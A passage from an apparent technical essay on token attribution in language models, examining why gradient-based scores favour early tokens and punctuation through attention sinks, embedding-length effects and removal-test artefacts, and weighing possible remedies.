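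A word's position can also affect its score. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, scored the words of spoken stories with GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2. They used conductance, an extension of IG that measures how much of a word's attribution passes through each layer. Attribution in the early layers depended more on the type of word, while attribution in the final layer mostly reflected the word's position. The dependence on word type does not by itself show that function words score high. The researchers used a ten-word window that moved forward one word at a time, so each word appeared at every distance from the prediction. Because the window was so short, the results provide little evidence about long prompts.

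Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, trained BERT to predict how guilty readers would think a suspect was, and asked readers to highlight the passages behind their ratings. Words that readers highlighted more often than chance had higher IG scores on average, but the size of a word's score was almost unrelated to how often readers highlighted it (correlation 0.07). The model may have used different words from those the readers highlighted. Training it on the highlights as well improved its predictions, which fits that explanation.

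In 2018 Shi Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left. A question about what Tesla spent an investor's money on was reduced to "did", and the model gave its original answer with more confidence than before. Feng and colleagues took this as a sign that models are overconfident on unnatural inputs. A score that ranks "did" first on such an input would describe the model correctly.

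### Steep slopes with little effect

A gradient norm measures sensitivity, and a target can be very sensitive to a token that contributed almost nothing. In 2020 Junlin Wang and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by combining a language model with a second network that had large gradients but almost no effect on the predictions. The combined model's gradients were largest for words the researchers had chosen, such as function words.

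For example, adding a small ripple, 0.001 sin(10,000*x*), to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but the ripple's slope reaches 10 and its second derivative reaches 100,000. If the rest of the function has slopes and second derivatives of around 1, the ripple dominates the gradient, and the curvature even more.

Normal training produces attention heads in which the token with the steepest slope contributes almost nothing, though there is no obvious reason it would produce a ripple like this one.

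### Attention sinks

The weights of an attention head must add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token has useful information. Many heads put most of it on the first token, which every later position can attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention never brings it information from other tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

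The token's meaning appears to matter little. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports an experiment that put the same mask token at a fixed position in every training text. When the mask token was near the beginning, it got the attention that the first token usually gets. When it was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token was the sink again.

Sinks also persist in recent designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a separate, learnable sink to its model to absorb the spare attention. This worked in some heads, but in others the first token still received most of the spare attention, and the final design omitted the learnable sink.

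According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the value vector of the first token is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the output. Suppose the first token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while "France" has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. The output is 1, all of it from "France". But the slope of the output with respect to each value is the attention weight, so a gradient norm taken at the values would score the first token nine times higher than "France". Multiplying each slope by its value gives the correct contributions, 0 for the first token and 1 for "France".

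Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured this concentration of gradients during training. If *a_ts* is the weight that position *t* gives to position *s*, and *g_t* is the gradient at the head's output at position *t*, then the gradient for the value vector at position *s* is

∇_{v_s} L = Σ_{t≥s} a_ts g_t,

where *L* is the training loss. When many later positions attend to the first token, their gradients all add up there. In Qwen, Llama and GLM models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

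These figures probably overstate the effect on a token attribution score. The training loss covers predictions at every position, but an attribution method usually explains only one prediction. Chen and colleagues also combined the gradients from a whole batch of texts, 512 for the existing models, before measuring their length. If the first token's gradients have the same length and direction in every text, their sum is 512 times as long as one of them. Unrelated gradients of that length partly cancel, so their sum is only about 23 times as long as one of them. Agreement between texts could therefore produce a ratio of about 23 even if the gradients within each text were equally long.

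The measurement was also made at the input to attention, after normalisation, and the gradient shrinks again when it passes back through the normalisation step. It shrinks more for longer internal vectors, and in many layers the first token's vector is extremely long. Chen and colleagues found that, for most layers, the total gradient on the running sum barely changed. Attention sinks are a plausible reason for high scores on early tokens, but a 10- to 100-fold excess inside a layer doesn't imply a similar excess at the embedding.

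### Short embeddings

The length of the embedding itself may also matter. Suppose a model reads a token's embedding *x* only through a normalisation step. As before, *f*(*cx*) = *f*(*x*) for any positive number *c*. Differentiating once and then twice with respect to *x* gives

∇f(cx) = ∇f(x) / c and H(cx) = H(x) / c².

Normalisation keeps only an embedding's direction, and a nudge of fixed length turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. Halving the length of the embedding therefore doubles every slope and quadruples every second derivative, although the model's output is exactly the same. If one embedding is a quarter as long as another and the two are otherwise equivalent, its gradient norm is 4 times as large and its curvature score 16 times as large.

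This could explain why curvature favours marginal tokens more than the gradient does, if those tokens have short embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues believed that training tends to shorten the embeddings of unimportant words, but this may differ between models. It is easy to check by reading the lengths directly from a model's embedding table. The squared gradient, which Pramanik and colleagues tried as a replacement for curvature, also grows with 1/*c*², so it would share the bias.

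The derivation is exact only for the first attention block, which reads the embedding through normalisation alone. Later blocks normalise the running sum, which contains the original embedding and everything the model has added to it. Once those additions are much longer than the embedding, they mostly determine the length of the sum, and the embedding's length matters less. The small constant in the normalisation formula also limits the effect for very short vectors.

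The bias can reverse inside the network. The first token's internal vector is unusually long in many layers, so derivatives that pass through normalisation there are unusually small. A method that takes derivatives with respect to these internal vectors, as HETA's last-layers shortcut presumably does, could understate the first token, whereas an embedding-level score overstates it.

### When the model uses punctuation

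A high score for a comma may still be correct. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted function words and punctuation from two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong, and measured the models' accuracy. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of other text. In one condition, they asked GPT-4o to delete only the function words and punctuation that were not needed for the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

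| Model and benchmark | Original | No function words | No punctuation | Neither | GPT-4o's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, MMLU | 39.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 42.3 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 36.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, BABILong | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
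| Mistral 7B, BABILong | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, BABILong | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, BABILong | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Without function words and punctuation, Llama 3 8B lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Removing only the punctuation lowered scores by about one percentage point on MMLU but by three to five on BABILong, where full stops separate the facts from the surrounding text.

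The models clearly do worse without these tokens, but the reason is less certain. The experiment didn't test deleting the same number of nouns or random tokens, so it can't show that function words and punctuation matter more than their number would suggest. The models may also do worse because the shortened text is unlike ordinary writing. On BABILong, Mistral and Qwen did slightly worse after GPT-4o's selective deletions than after the deletion of every function word and punctuation mark, so the amount of deleted text alone doesn't explain the losses.

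Razzhigaev and colleagues argue that models use tokens of little meaning to store context. To test this, they took one token's internal vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. This shows that the information is present at those positions, but not that the model later reads it from there.

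Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, studied how models use punctuation. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then zeroed internal vectors in one layer at a time. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model needed the vectors at full stops and question marks to answer and could also answer from those vectors alone. This was true of only one of the DeepSeek model's 24 layers and none of the Gemma model's.

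The result for GPT-2 depends largely on the question mark, which is the last token in the paper's example prompt. A decoder-only model normally computes its answer from the vector at the last position, so that vector would be essential in late layers whatever the token was.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at a prompt's first full stop with the vector from another prompt. For example, they gave the full stop after "Dave is nice" the vector from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. When they replaced the vector at layer 4, DeepSeek answered according to the new sentence about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent at other layers. The replacement also had its largest effect on GPT-2 at layer 4, but it had almost no effect on Gemma. Some models therefore carry a sentence's content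 in its full stop, at least for a few layers.

Even so, the full stop's embedding may not warrant a high score. The content stored at the full stop's position came from "Ben" and "purple", and a derivative with respect to the input embeddings attributes that content to those words. The full stop's own embedding receives a score only for its own effects, such as causing the model to gather the content there. Methods such as Grad-ELLM, which score internal positions and assign each score to the word at that position, are more likely to attribute the whole sentence's effect to the full stop.

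Attention sinks may also be useful. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* suggests that they could keep token vectors from becoming too similar across layers. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, cites a recent argument that the sink carries global information that influences the output.

### What happens when a test zeroes the sink

An attention sink can strongly affect a prediction without supplying any information about it, so a removal test may not show whether a high score for the first token is right. If the sink's value vector is zero and its attention weight is *a*_0, the head's output is (1 − *a*_0) times the weighted average of the other tokens' values, so the sink only scales what the rest of the prompt contributes.

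Suppose that in one attention head the product of query and key is 5 for the first token and 0 for each of nine others. The first token then gets 94 per cent of the attention, and the other nine share 6 per cent. In a Llama-style model without bias terms, zeroing the first token's embedding leaves a zero vector at that position in every layer, because the position can attend only to itself. Its key is then zero too, so the product falls from 5 to 0 and all ten tokens get equal weight. The other nine now share 90 per cent of the attention, and the head passes on about 16 times as much of their content as before. If this happens in many heads, the prediction may collapse, and a score that ranked the first token highest will look accurate because zeroing the token disrupted attention, not because its meaning mattered to the prediction.

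Deleting the first token may do less damage than zeroing it, because the next token becomes first and can serve as the new sink. Which score performs best can therefore depend on whether tokens are deleted or zeroed.

Liu and colleagues zeroed the top-ranked tokens and don't mention exempting the first token of the prompt. HETA masks each prompt token in turn, including the first, so its masking term would already include the damage that a later removal test measures.

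The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that this problem did not dominate their test. IG gave early tokens high scores in their example, so it should have benefited most if zeroing those tokens were especially destructive. Yet it did much worse than the gradient norm on LLaMA-3.2 3B. But the example is only one text, and IG may not favour early tokens as strongly in the benchmark passages. Repeating the test with the first token exempt from zeroing would be a direct check. Adding a ranking that always puts the first token on top and orders the rest at random would show how much of the AOPC comes from that token alone.

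### Remedies and what they hide

HETA's gate reduces the scores of sinks because it multiplies attention by the size of the vector that each head passes on. If the first token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a vector of size 0.1, while "France" has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of size 5, the products are 0.09 and 0.5. The first token's share of the gate is then 15 per cent instead of 90.

However, the gate also leaves out the sink's control over the size of the head's output. In the earlier example, where the head's output was 1, raising the first token's attention score would lower the output, with a slope of 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9. An ordinary gradient includes this effect. The gate measures only what a token passes on, and CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so neither includes it.

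Contrastive targets remove tokens that support both candidates about equally, such as the comma and "and" in "She bought apples, pears and" when the candidates are "plums" and "peaches". These tokens help explain why the model continued with a fruit at all, but this contrast hides them. A contrastive gradient norm also doesn't correct for short embeddings, because a short embedding enlarges the gradients of both logits, and so their difference, by the same factor.

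The simplest remedy is to leave punctuation out. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, did this when they used attribution scores to choose which Polish words to misspell in tests of language models. Leaving it out made sense there because a comma can't be misspelled. They also argue that including punctuation could make word scores less faithful to the semantic content of the text. This is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a score can match the content of the text without matching what the model used. If punctuation received 60 per cent of the total score, a plot without it would make the remaining words seem to explain everything. Stating how much of the total went to the omitted tokens would avoid this.

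Scaling by the actual displacement deals with short embeddings more directly. The slope is proportional to 1/*c* and the step is proportional to *c*, so their product does not depend on *c*. The second-order correction does not depend on *c* either, because the curvature is proportional to 1/*c*² and the step appears twice. This is another reason to prefer a signed correction to a curvature score.

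The result still depends on how the embedding is changed. If the step is towards zero, normalisation cancels the first-order estimate, as shown earlier. A step towards another word's embedding avoids this, but if that embedding is much longer than the original, the estimate multiplies a large slope by a large step and can be far too high. It is therefore safer to use a replacement embedding of similar length.

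For a particular comma, replacing it with a semicolon is often more informative than any of these corrections. The other tokens stay in position, and the first token remains available as a sink. If the comma had a high gradient norm but the prediction hardly changes, the score probably reflected a steep local slope rather than a large effect. If the prediction changes a lot, the model distinguishes between the two marks, and at least some of the comma's score is justified. A small change doesn't prove that the comma was irrelevant, because the model may use both marks to store information about the preceding clause.
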